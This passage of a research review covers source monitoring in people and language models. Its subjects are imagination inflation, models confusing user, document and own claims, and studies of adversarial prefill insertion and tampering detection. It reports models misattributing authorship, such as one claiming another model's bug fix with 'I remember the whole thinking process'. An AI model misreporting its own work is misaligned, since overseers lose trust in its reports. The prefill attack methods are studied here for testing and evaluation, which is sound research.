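The usual reply is that regression should affect the control events too, if researchers choose them in the same way. Regression can explain the rise that both kinds of event share, which in Pezdek and Eddy's data is more than half of the total, but not a reliable gap between them. Brewin and Andrews looked at nine data sets that showed significant imagination inflation and reported the necessary averages. Confidence in the control events had risen in five and fallen in four. They conclude that regression probably contributed little to the effect.

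Another possibility is that imagining an event sometimes brings back a true memory of it. To address this, Mazzoni and Memon asked people about a procedure that doctors in the study's country had not used, the removal of a skin sample from the little finger. After imagining it, people still became more confident that it had happened to them, though by less than half a point.

Whatever the cause, the effect is usually small. Of 17 data sets with a valid test, 11 showed significant inflation. In 13 of the 14 that reported average ratings before and after, imagining added no more than one point to the change seen in controls, and the averages stayed in the lower half of the scale. Most participants still thought the events had probably not happened. Brewin and Andrews note other researchers' suggestion that imagining an event makes people less sure that it did not happen, rather than convincing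 them that it did.

Researchers rarely know what happened in someone's childhood, so in 1998 Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger tested memory for simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick. In a first session, participants performed some actions, imagined others and only heard others described. In a later session, they imagined some actions up to five times. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say wrongly afterwards that they had performed it in the first session. Repetition has had less effect on beliefs about childhood. Three studies in Brewin and Andrews's review varied how often people imagined an event, and none found a significant increase in belief that it had happened.

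A recent experiment provides stronger evidence for the basic effect because Dudek and Polczyk published their hypotheses and a planned sample of 300 before collecting any data (*Memory distrust and imagination inflation*, 2024). They mainly wanted to know whether people who distrust their own memory are more susceptible. They stopped early because of limited funds and difficulties with recruitment, and the results they published in 2025 cover 279 people. Each participant imagined a random three of six target events, and the other three served as controls. Confidence rose by 0.74 points for imagined events and 0.18 for controls. Because the imagined events were chosen at random, regression to the mean cannot readily explain the gap of about half a point.

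The results did not support the hypotheses about distrust. Before the second rating, half of the participants were falsely told they had done badly on a memory test and given vague statements designed to make them doubt their memory. They then trusted their memory much less, but imagining events did not raise their confidence that the events had happened any more than it did for the other participants. People who generally worried about having false memories were no more susceptible to this effect.

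Dudek and Polczyk also tested two cues meant to help people separate imagined events from remembered ones. For one, participants imagined the event through their own eyes. People tend to see older memories as an outside observer would, so a first-person image should feel less like a childhood memory. For the other, participants judged how plausible each event was for a typical person before rating it again, which gave them another explanation for its familiarity. Among people who had not received the false feedback meant to undermine their trust, confidence in imagined events rose by 1.15 points with no cue, 0.63 with one and 0.40 with both. The cues did not help people who had received the feedback, but the overall test for a difference between the two groups was not significant, so it is unclear whether doubt cancels the benefit.

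### When imagining prevents errors

Imagining can also make memory more accurate. In *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, Maraver, Lapa and colleagues (2021) asked 120 people to imagine, memorise or just pay attention to 60 sentences such as "The karate champion hit the cinder block", and then to fill in the missing verbs. Readers often remember later that the champion broke the block, which the sentence only implies. People who imagined the sentences supplied the implied verb 36% of the time, compared with 49% for those who memorised them and 46% for those who just paid attention. The imagining group also recalled the correct verb more often.

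The comparison was not quite fair, because the people who imagined had five free seconds after each sentence while the others did arithmetic. A second experiment tested imagining and memorising both with free time and with arithmetic. With free time, the error rates were 38% for imagining and 45% for memorising, and with arithmetic they were 44% and 48%. The reduction in errors from imagining was statistically significant, but a further analysis, which weighed the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, clearly supported an effect only in the first experiment.

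Maraver and colleagues suggest that picturing a sentence gives people more distinctive details to check their memory against. The effect of imagining probably also depends on what people imagine. Their participants pictured something they had read, which strengthened a true memory. In studies of imagination inflation, people picture something that may never have happened, so there is often no true memory to strengthen.

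### Hypotheses for language models

These findings do not establish anything about language models, but they suggest hypotheses that researchers can test.

Suppose the user in the launch example proposes a raffle, and the model develops it into a prize draw with three ticket levels. If models are like people in this respect, the model should later claim the raffle as its own suggestion more often than if it had only repeated the idea. To test this fairly, researchers would randomly choose which of the user's ideas the model improves, repeats or ignores. They would also ask the model for both its own suggestions and the user's, since it could mistake either for the other.

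Experimenters can separate causes more easily in a model than in a person. They could have the model write an improvement, prefill the same text in the assistant's turn, or put it in the user's turn. If false claims increase only when the model generated the improvement, generating it is the cause. If a prefill has the same effect, the role tag or the wording must be enough. If the text has this effect even in the user's turn, the wording alone is enough.

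The experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks suggest that models will make more mistakes when nobody asks about sources. A model might correctly answer that the user proposed the raffle, yet write "I proposed a raffle" in a progress report. When asked for fresh ideas, it might also offer one that the user had already mentioned. (Copying from training texts is a separate problem, because the original is not in the conversation.)

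Imagination inflation suggests that the more a model elaborates a hypothetical, the more likely it is to treat it later as fact. If the user says "Suppose 500 people come" and has the model plan the seating, food and staffing, the model may later treat 500 as the expected attendance. To test this, researchers would need control assumptions that the user mentions but the model never develops. If they chose only assumptions that the model had first rated as unlikely, random variation in its ratings would produce regression to the mean here too. The effect in people is about half a point on an eight-point scale, so a small test could easily miss an effect of similar size in a model.

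A model could wrongly infer that a user who asked a caterer for a quote has booked the caterer, just as readers infer that the block broke. If the results of Maraver and colleagues carry over to models, asking the model to elaborate on exactly what the user did should make such errors rarer.

The analogy fails in important ways because people have to work from whatever they remember, whereas a model can reread its context window word for word, including the role tags and the word "suppose". While the original turns are still in context, a week's delay makes no difference, and a mistake about the source cannot result from a missing record. The closest equivalent to forgetting is compaction, or a new session that starts from saved notes. Afendulev and colleagues found that a model may not consult the text when asked about a source, even when the full text is in context.

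A language model also has no perceptual memory of past events, so it cannot recognise something imagined by its lack of sensory detail. It cannot picture an idea without putting it into words. A model asked to imagine a raffle will write a description of one, so it generates text just as it would if asked to improve the idea. Imagining and improving may therefore not differ in models as they do in people, and both may make false claims more likely.

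The mechanism behind imagination inflation may not carry over to models either. In *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs*, Puddifoot and Bortolotti (2018) attribute the effect partly to people using some of the same mental systems to remember the past and imagine the future, and partly to the way people reconstruct memories instead of replaying them. A model doesn't need to reconstruct a hypothetical that is still in its context. If it later treats the 500 guests as a fact, it may have overlooked the word "suppose", or a summary may have dropped that word. Running the same test once with the full conversation and once with only the summary would help separate these explanations.

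## Asking models who supplied a claim in the same conversation

The simplest way to test source monitoring in a language model is to ask it who supplied something while the whole conversation is still in its context window. *Memory Traces* (2024), an early comparison of language models with human memory, suggested that models are poor at preserving information about where something came from. Two studies from 2026 provide firmer evidence. One asked models where a word came from, and the other measured whether models follow the user, a document or their own knowledge when the three disagree.

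### A word-pair test for language models

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a word-pair task that psychologists use with people. In some trials, the user's message gave both words of a pair and the model had to copy the second. In others, the message gave the first word and a blank, which the model had to fill with a word of its own. The model then had to label the second word "external" if the message had supplied it or "internal" if the model had chosen it, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

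The model wrote the second word in its own turn in both cases, so the assistant tag could not show who had supplied it. The only evidence was in the user's message, which contained either the word or a blank.

The researchers tested six open models: Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, a variant of each trained to withstand compression, Llama 3.3 70B, and the larger Llama 4 16x17B. They arranged the task in three ways. In the single-turn layout, the model completed the pair and judged the source in one reply. In the chained layout, it did each step in a separate turn. In the delayed layout, it completed 10 or 20 pairs in a row, then saw only the first word of each and had to say where the second word came from.

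In both immediate layouts, all six models correctly labelled every word they had generated. This was a fairly easy test, because the blank was in the message they were answering or only a few turns back. A model that tends to answer "internal" will also do well on its own words. In the chained layout, Gemma 3 12B labelled 47.9% of the supplied words correctly, so it attributed about half of the user's words to itself. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 94.4% of supplied words correctly in a single turn and 100% in the chained layout.

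### Copying errors

Some of these mistakes began before the models were asked about the source, when they wrote a different word from the one they had to copy. Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination. In the immediate tests, these errors were the strongest predictor of a wrong source label.

Splitting the task into turns improved Gemma 3 12B's copying but made its source judgements worse. In the single-turn layout, it miscopied 63.2% of the supplied words and correctly labelled the source of all 53 it copied accurately. In the chained layout, it miscopied only 10.4% of the words but gave the right source for just 53.5% of those it copied accurately. The other models rarely mislabelled a word they had copied correctly.

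When a model replaces a supplied word with another, the source question no longer has a clear answer. "Internal" fairly describes the word the model wrote, but the scoring counts it as a mistake. In ordinary use, a user might give a launch date of 14 May and the model might write down 15 May, and it would then be unclear who supplied the date in the model's notes. A test of source monitoring therefore needs to check first that the model has reproduced the claim.

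### After a delay

The pattern reversed in the delayed test. Without feedback, the models correctly labelled 76.3% of the supplied words but only 38.5% of the words they had generated.

Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the supplied words left richer traces, as perceived events do in people, but a preference for answering "external" would produce the same gap. Taking "internal" as the target answer, the hit rate H is 0.385 and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − 0.763 = 0.237. The corresponding z values are −0.29 and −0.72, so:

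d′ = −0.29 − (−0.72) ≈ 0.4

c = −(−0.29 − 0.72) / 2 ≈ +0.5

Overall, the models could barely tell the two sources apart and clearly leaned towards answering "external". An unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would be correct about 58% of the time on each source.

Even this overstates how well most of the models did. Ranjan and colleagues also computed d′ for each simulated conversation, and most models averaged close to zero without feedback. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20. A score of 2.01 is high for so short a test, because a perfect run with five words from each source scores only about 2.8 after the usual adjustment of extreme rates.

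The compressed variant of Gemma 3 27B showed extreme bias. In 376 of its 400 conversations without feedback, it labelled all of its own words "external".

Copying errors explain little of this. When the researchers counted only words that the models had copied correctly, accuracy on supplied words without feedback was 79.1%, far below the near-perfect scores on the immediate tests. The models had to find the message containing the test word and check whether it also contained a blank. Most apparently failed to do this with as few as ten pairs.

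### What feedback changed

In half of the delayed conversations, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer. While the model was completing pairs, the feedback indicated whether it had followed the instructions and, for supplied words, also labeled the trial as "perceived". During the test, the feedback gave the correct label for the previous word. These conversations therefore contained an additional, explicit record of where words had come from.

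| Delayed test | Supplied words correct | Own words correct | Pooled d′ | Pooled c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 0.42 | +0.51 |
| With feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages. Feedback removed the preference for "external" but did not make the models better at telling the sources apart. The averages look much like a shift in criterion alone, although Ranjan and colleagues suggest that feedback also improved judgements of self-generated words.

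Individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 70B improved to a d′ of 2.28 after 10 pairs. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, so it tended to call its own words external and the user's words internal. The cause of this inversion is unknown. Repeating the last correct label would produce an inversion too weak to explain the model's score. In a short list with equal numbers of both kinds, the next word is slightly more likely to be of the other kind, so with five of each, this strategy would be right about 44% of the time.

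Along with the corrections, feedback multiplied by 3.7 the odds that the model would miscopy the material it was supposed to remember.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the delayed test, average confidence on the six-point scale was only 0.06 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones without feedback, and 0.06 points lower with it. For Llama 3.3 70B with feedback after 10 pairs, the chance that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one was only about 34%, where 50% would mean no relationship. This figure compares answers across both sources, and the model's confidence differed between them. Among supplied words alone, feedback made its confidence more informative.

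None of the six models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, and the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and the others suggests that the results may not carry over to better models. Size alone did not predict success, since Llama 4 did no better than some models with fewer total parameters. The test also used bare word pairs, which give a model less context than a real conversation, where a claim usually has a topic and a reason for being made.

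The format may also have made the task harder. In the delayed test, the model replied with only a label and a confidence rating, so it could not first quote the relevant message and then judge it. The researchers kept the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, at zero throughout. They also used the default maximum context length in Ollama, the software that ran the models. If the longest conversations exceeded that limit, the models may not have seen the earliest pairs, but this is unlikely to explain the failures after only ten pairs without feedback.

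### When the model, the user and a document disagree

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) covers all three kinds of source. The researchers gave multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and arithmetic to 27 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, eight versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, and 17 versions of Qwen3.

Each question appeared in 13 forms. One contained only the question, which showed what the model would answer from its own knowledge. Four added a right or wrong claim from either the user or a document. The other eight included a claim from each source, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. One question asked where revolving doors serve as a security measure, and the right answer was a bank. A misleading user claim was "The answer is department store, I assume", and the document version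 ended in "documents say". The wrong claims shown to each model used either its own mistaken answer or the wrong option to which it gave the highest probability.

Both claims appeared in the prompt just before the question, and the document was not given its own message or tool result. The experiment therefore changed a claim's stated origin but not its role tag.

To measure the influence of each source, Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of a correct answer:

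log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_P·P + δ_U·U + β_U·U·u + δ_D·D + β_D·D·d

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and P is 1 if the model answers correctly unaided. U is 1 if the user makes a claim, and u is 1 if that claim is right. D and d are the same for a document. A correct claim from the user multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(δ_U + β_U) compared with no claim from the user, and the factor for a document has the same form. The factor for the model's own knowledge is e^(β_P). For GPT-4o mini on everyday knowledge, the factors were 12.1 for the user, 18.4 for a document and 33.8 for the model's own knowledge.

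Dividing each factor by the sum of all three gives its share of the influence. The share for a model's own knowledge averaged 44% across all models and question sets, and was about 77% for GPT-4o. These shares are a little misleading, because the factor for a model's own knowledge compares being right with being wrong, while the other two compare a correct claim with no claim. This doesn't affect the comparison between user and document.

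Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. On average, the user's factor was about 0.9 times the document's, so the preference was usually mild. The ratio ranged from 0.43 for one version of Qwen3 to 1.55 for one version of Llama 3.1, where the user had more influence.

Position made a larger difference than source. The table shows the median share of influence in each order.

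| Questions | Claim just before the question | User's share | Document's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | User's | 29.1% | 21.7% |
| Everyday knowledge | Document's | 19.9% | 35.8% |
| Arithmetic | User's | 28.1% | 19.9% |
| Arithmetic | Document's | 16.6% | 38.0% |

Whichever claim came last had more influence, though documents gained more from coming last than users did. The models gave the two sources nearly equal weight when the researchers replaced the bare claims with sentences that restated the question's content. The average ratio of user to document influence rose from about 0.85 to between 0.97 and 0.99, even though the new sentences still named their source with phrases such as "from what I recall" or "according to recent findings".

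The models were also easy to mislead. When a model's own answer was wrong and a source supplied the right one, the model accepted the correction in 78% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the source and the questions. But when its own answer was right and a source contradicted it, the model kept its answer in only 31% to 41% of cases. Li and colleagues call this pattern "impressionable", and most of the 27 models fit it.

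### What training changed

Documents had more influence relative to users after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The average ratio of user to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85 in the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources, but they did not test this.

They also trained two models further. One version of the training used only plain questions, while the other mixed in all 13 forms, which included right, wrong and conflicting claims.

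| Model | Further training | Kept a right answer against a wrong claim | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 25% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain questions | 38% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | All 13 forms | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 18% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain questions | 31% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | All 13 forms | 67% | 65% |

The mixed training made both models much harder to mislead, but also less likely to accept correct claims. If accepting a right claim counts as a hit and giving up a right answer as a false alarm, Qwen3's d′ rises from about 0.5 to 0.8, and its strong bias towards accepting claims disappears. Most of the change is therefore in how readily Qwen3 accepts claims in general, with a smaller gain in its ability to tell right claims from wrong ones.

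This training taught the models when to rely on their own answers. It could not have taught them whether to trust the user or the document more, because the claims from each were right equally often.

### Siding with a source and reporting it

Li and colleagues recorded which answer each model chose but did not ask the models where any claim came from. A model might follow the document every time because the document's claim came last, yet be unable to name that claim's source.

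In the launch example, suppose the user says tickets cost $35 and the event page lists them at $40. A model could write the page's figure in the programme but, when later asked where it got that figure, wrongly answer that the user supplied it.

A preference between sources shows that their labels affect behaviour. The models' answers changed when the same claim was attributed to a document instead of a user, at least when the claims were short. Li and colleagues also told Qwen3 8B to answer using only the user's statement, only the document's or only its own knowledge, and each time it relied more on the source they named. To follow such an instruction, a model has to identify which statement came from which source, which is close to what a source report requires. However, a model could do this by matching phrases such as "documents say".

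When told to ignore both outside sources, the same model kept its right answers against wrong claims 57% of the time, up from 45%. It was as open to correct claims as before, which suggests that it only partly followed the instruction.

A better experiment would combine the two studies. After each conflict, researchers could ask the model who made the claim it adopted and who made the one it rejected. They could balance the order and include some claims that nobody had made. Afendulev and colleagues found that models use some of the same internal mechanisms to report a claim's source and to choose between sources, so errors in one might predict errors in the other.

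### Who said what in a group

When several people take part in a conversation, a model also has to tell users apart. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on shared assistants, describes cases in households, care settings and vehicles in which an assistant linked one person's history to another person.

*SocialMemBench* (Owolabi, 2026) tested speaker attribution in artificial group chats with 4 to 30 members. In one type of question, the model had to identify who had expressed a particular view when two people were plausible candidates. Given the full chat with speakers' names, GPT-4o mini answered 75% of these correctly. Its average score across all nine types of question was only 0.37, so finding the speaker was one of the easier tasks. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged at least 0.93 on every type, although Owolabi also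 used its answers to filter the chats. When memory software had replaced the chat with extracted facts, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the speaker questions fell to 25–46%.

These chats were short, roughly 7,000 tokens per group. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated a simulated year of workplace chats for each of five projects, about 10,000 messages per project. Gemini 3 Flash, which could read a whole project at once, correctly answered 97.7% of questions that depended on a single fact, but only 26.5% of those that required connecting several, such as which task the owner of Task A took on next.

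Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of tracking many speakers across groups. But when they gave the model only the relevant stretches of dialogue, it answered 88.4% of the multi-step questions correctly. (Their abstract reports 26% for this condition, but the detailed results show that 26% was the score with the full conversation.) So the main obstacle seems to have been finding and connecting the right messages among thousands. Attribution may have contributed, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

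In group conversations, the correct answer to a question can also depend on who is asking, because colleagues have different preferences or use the same term differently. One engineer may use "token" to mean a piece of text, while another uses it to mean a login credential. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) wrote questions of this kind for *GroupMemBench*. The best memory system they tested answered 46.0% correctly. The score is low partly because they kept only questions that a standard retrieval system got wrong.

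When people talk about each other, a model needs to track whom a claim is about as well as who made it. If Alice says that Bob has agreed to a plan, Alice is the source of the claim and Bob is its subject. In *SpeakerMem-R1*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) store the source and subject separately, so that the system can find the claim when asked about Bob's position without treating it as something Bob said. They also gave a newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, the complete chats from Owolabi's benchmark. It answered 71.3% of questions correctly across all types, so the score doesn't show how well it identified speakers.

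A claim may also pass through several turns before it reaches an answer. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes software that traces the chain from outside the model. The software finds the turns an answer depends on, then the earlier turns those depend on. It recovered 82% to 94% of the true sources in four open models. Methods that examined the whole transcript in a single pass recovered only 11% to 38%, because they tended to miss the earlier links.

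Recordings don't label each speaker by name, as written chats normally do. In *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), a transcription test, Gemini 3.7 Flash had an error rate of 0.387 with two speakers and 1.113 in the most crowded recordings. The error rate includes misheard words, words credited to the wrong person, and words that nobody said, and it can exceed 1 because of this last group. Some of the increase may therefore come from difficulty hearing overlapping speech.

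*HEAR Who Said What* (2026) provides more direct evidence, finding that most of the leading speech models it tested failed at basic speaker attribution. When the content of a remark suggested who might have made it, the models relied on the content and ignored the voice. The researchers then trained a model to use the voices, and its attribution also improved on other sets of recordings.

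## Whether models recognise and favour their own words

Safety researchers often use prefilling, which inserts text into a model's own turn, to see how the model behaves partway through a situation that rarely arises naturally. The results may be misleading if the model can tell that it didn't write the text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues therefore tested how well models can tell whether they wrote the text in their own turns, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Other researchers have asked whether models judge their own words more favourably than someone else's.

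### "Me" or "not me"

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 write 1,527 questions about everyday tastes, each with two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each model every question in seven wordings and kept only the questions for which that model chose the same option every time. They avoided serious topics because a model that rejects inserted text about seizing power may be reacting to the content without noticing that someone else wrote it. Eight models gave enough consistent answers to be included.

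The researchers then inserted one of three kinds of text into the assistant's turn: the start of a passage of reasoning, roughly the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. The text argued either for or against the model's usual option. In the main tests, the tested model had written this text itself, but in a separate conversation where it was told to defend a given option.

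After replying, the model was asked whether it had written all of its earlier text ("me") or whether someone had inserted some of it ("not me"). It had to answer immediately, without reasoning first.

When inserted reasoning argued against its usual choice, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. It never answered "not me" about an untouched conversation, so it was right about 100% of those. Balanced accuracy is the average of that figure and the share of insertions it caught, x:

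(x + 100%) / 2 = 67.6%, so x ≈ 35%

Opus therefore missed almost two-thirds of the insertions. A model that caught 80% of insertions but disowned 45% of its own replies would have almost the same balanced accuracy but make very different errors.

Opus also caught about 35% of the inserted openings but only 9% of the complete earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, catching 89% of the inserted reasoning and 66% of the openings, with false-alarm rates of 4% or less. Four of the eight models almost never answered "not me".

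These rates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In one comparison, Opus's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning was 72% with the standard question, 86% when the question listed signs to look for, and 96% when the model could reason before answering. Under the most favourable conditions, it caught 95% of these insertions. It did worse than usual when asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of a possible insertion. A quick answer of "me" is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot detect the insertion.

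### Noticing an insertion and returning to one's usual answer

A model can also react to inserted text without identifying it as foreign. Opus normally prefers a wildflower garden to a manicured lawn. After an inserted answer favoured the lawn, Opus switched back to wildflowers and explained that its "first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued", treating the inserted answer as its own. Wang and colleagues call this return to the usual answer "resistance", and Opus did it in 48.6% of cases where the inserted reasoning opposed its usual answer.

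Models that were better at noticing insertions were not generally more likely to resist them by returning to their usual answers. The correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08 across models, types of insertion and directions of argument. But this correlation compares averages, so it does not rule out a link between the two within one model's replies. The published shares imply that, when reasoning was inserted, Opus returned to its usual answer in about 69% of the cases it later flagged and 38% of those it didn't.

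This link may arise partly because the authorship question came after the reply. If the model had switched options, its context could contain reasoning for one option followed by an answer for the other. Opus mentioned such a contradiction in half of its explanations for flagging a complete earlier answer.

Detection and resistance also depended on different features of the text. For Opus, the odds of resistance were about 32 times higher when the inserted text argued against its usual choice instead of for it, but the odds of detection were only 1.7 times higher. Having another model rephrase the inserted text multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 and had little or no effect on resistance. This pattern held for the Claude models but not for Gemini 3 Flash, whose detection depended on which side the text argued for and not on its style.

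The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and AI conduct. Opus now returned to its usual answer in 87% of cases with inserted reasoning, but its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell to 53%, close to chance. When it objected, it blamed the question or described the inserted text as its own mistake, as in "my previous answer was overthought". Its answers give almost no sign that it recognised the text as foreign, even when it firmly returned to its usual answer.

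### What gives an insertion away

Wang and colleagues also had an AI judge sort the reasons Opus gave when it correctly flagged an insertion. For inserted reasoning, Opus cited an odd structure in 97% of its explanations, mainly because the reasoning was inside a visible tag that Opus rarely writes in casual replies. The tag was there because the researchers could not insert text into the model's hidden reasoning and had to put it in the visible reply. For inserted openings, Opus cited style in 77% of its explanations and claims it would not normally make, such as having a favourite kind of sweet, in 57%.

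A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its answers, but experiments confirm that changing the style of the insertions affects how often models detect them. When the writer of the insertions was given five of the tested model's ordinary replies to imitate, Opus's detection rates for the three types of insertion fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Some exaggerated styles had the opposite effect. Opus flagged 93% of insertions rewritten in pirate dialect. Gemma 3 27B, which had seemed unable to detect any insertions, flagged 96% of those rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect, but only 1% of those in capital letters.

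In longer transcripts, the cues had even less to do with authorship. Six models each completed coding tasks and held everyday chats, then judged whether they had written a given transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on coding and 74% on chats. Letting Opus reason first lowered its coding score to 52%, although reasoning had helped it with the questions about taste.

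Some models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. When shown a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended in a passing test, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed the work as its own and added, "I remember the whole thinking process". Stray formatting also affected models' answers. The testing software had attached hidden identifiers to GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written the text. Removing the identifiers changed Opus's answers by 24 percentage points on about 100 chats, and by 8.5 points in the other direction on a smaller set of coding tasks.

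Opus also answered "not me" for 88% of transcripts in which an AI agent had seriously misbehaved. The researchers had no comparable transcripts that Opus had produced, so it may have been responding to the misbehaviour rather than recognising that the text was not its own.

### Knowledge of authorship or inference from resemblance

A standard language model keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated. Given the same preceding text, it computes essentially the same key-value cache for a sentence whether it generated the sentence or the harness supplied it. The cache can reflect how well each word fits what the model would have written at that point, but a perfect imitation would fit just as well as the original. (The next section covers experiments in which injecting a concept into the activations before a prefill changes whether the model accepts the prefilled word.)

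As this account predicts, imitation succeeds in hiding insertions. Judging authorship by resemblance is not unreasonable, since people also infer the source of a memory from its features. But a model that relies on resemblance will claim a good imitation as its own, and may disown something unusual that it wrote.

Wang and colleagues tested how well 14 models could use resemblance alone to tell whether an assistant turn had been replaced. They took 198 conversations from public collections and replaced one assistant turn in most of the test versions. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that this turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80, which means it would rate a randomly chosen replaced turn higher than a randomly chosen original about 80% of the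 time. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 50%, so they tended to give the original turns higher ratings than the replaced ones.

None of the tested models had written the original turns either. The ratings therefore measure how well a model notices that one turn doesn't match its neighbours, which a reader who took no part in the conversation could also do. It made little difference which model had supplied the replacement.

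Models almost never used this ability unprompted. When simply asked to continue the conversations, only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, each in fewer than 1% of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the researchers replaced an assistant turn with a passage about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100 when asked, but otherwise continued the original conversation without comment. People in Marsh, Landau and Hicks's experiments on unconscious plagiarism likewise made fewer source errors when told to attend to sources.

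### Recognising a text outside its conversation

A model can also judge a text's authorship when no role tag marks the text as the assistant's. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8B-Instruct*, had a small chat model summarise articles and continue passages that people had written. They later showed it one text at a time, written by either the model or a person, and asked whether it had written that text. They counted how often the model gave "yes" a higher probability for its own text than for the human text, so a general tendency to say "yes" would not raise the score.

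The chat model scored 57%, 61% and 66% on three sets of texts and 52%, no better than chance, on the fourth. The base model, which had no post-training, scored between 48% and 51% on all four. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model probably learned what its own writing is like during post-training. They found little sign that it relied on how predictable a text was, although that would have been a useful cue.

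When shown two texts side by side, the chat model at first seemed able to tell its own writing even from that of other AI models. Much of this apparent ability came from length, because its texts tended to be longer. After the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its writing from a person's, but mostly not from another chat model's. It was probably recognising the typical style of an AI assistant more than a style of its own.

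The researchers then looked for this judgement in the network's activations. They took 290 pairs of texts that the model had classified correctly and subtracted the average activations for human texts from those for the model's own texts. They call the resulting direction a self-recognition vector. Adding it in the middle layers while the model answered could make the model claim to have written every text, and subtracting it could make the model deny writing any of them. With the vector added, the model responded to a news article about election lawsuits with "I think that I wrote this!" Removing the vector's contribution cut the rate of authorship claims from about 50% to under 30%.

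Adding the vector while the model answered did not make it say "yes" more often to an unrelated question, which is evidence against a general push towards "yes". The researchers also tried adding the vector only to the tokens of the text being judged, not to the answer. This still changed what the model claimed to have written, including when it had to choose between two texts. The vector therefore affects how the model processes a text as well as how it answers.

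The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and conversational, and those that activated it least were unpleasant or highly technical. Chat training encourages the first kind of writing and discourages much of the second. The vector may represent "me" in some sense, but it seems to respond in large part to how closely a text resembles a typical assistant's reply.

*Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text* (Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find a small change in their own writing, a different task from judging a whole text. One model wrote a story, and another, or sometimes the same one, edited part of it. The first model then had to identify the edited part. Across 36,000 stories and six leading models, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. It was lower for longer stories and for edits near the beginning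 or end.

Wang and colleagues also asked models to identify the foreign sentences in a replaced turn. Opus 4.6, the best at rating whole turns, scored 0.12 out of 1, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.55 despite rating whole turns worse than chance. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that detecting an insertion and locating it are separate abilities. But in their published examples, every sentence of the replaced turn was foreign, so a model that simply listed every sentence would have scored perfectly. The edited stories test locating a change better because most of the text was still the author's own.

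### Training models to disown inserted replies

*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim, 2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers supplied the opening of a reply that the model would not normally have given, let the model finish it, and then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" On average, the models' answers described 25.3% of these replies as intended. The correct answer is not entirely clear, because the model had generated everything after the opening.

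The 25.3% also means little unless we know how often models claim their ordinary replies. Qwen3 14B showed the largest difference, claiming 87% of its ordinary replies and 13% of those with an inserted opening. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little difference or claimed the replies with an inserted opening more often.

When models disowned a reply, they usually said it broke their rules or they had not intended it. Harmless insertions made almost no difference to how often the Qwen models claimed a reply as their own, which suggests that these models were judging the content rather than its origin. The two Gemma models in this comparison distinguished harmless insertions at least as well as objectionable ones, so content does not explain every case. The wording of the question mattered too. When asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", three Qwen models almost always said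 no, whether or not anyone had.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained nine of the models to claim ordinary replies as their own and disown those with inserted openings. On requests from a collection not used in training, the gap between the two claim rates widened in all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, mainly because the models claimed more of their ordinary replies.

The training did not help with the question about tampering. Only three models had distinguished the two kinds of reply on that question before training, and all three did worse afterwards. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the two kinds fell from 12.7 percentage points to between 0 and 5.3, depending on the training method. The models had learned to answer one question about a reply, but had not learned to tell in general whether someone had inserted part of it.

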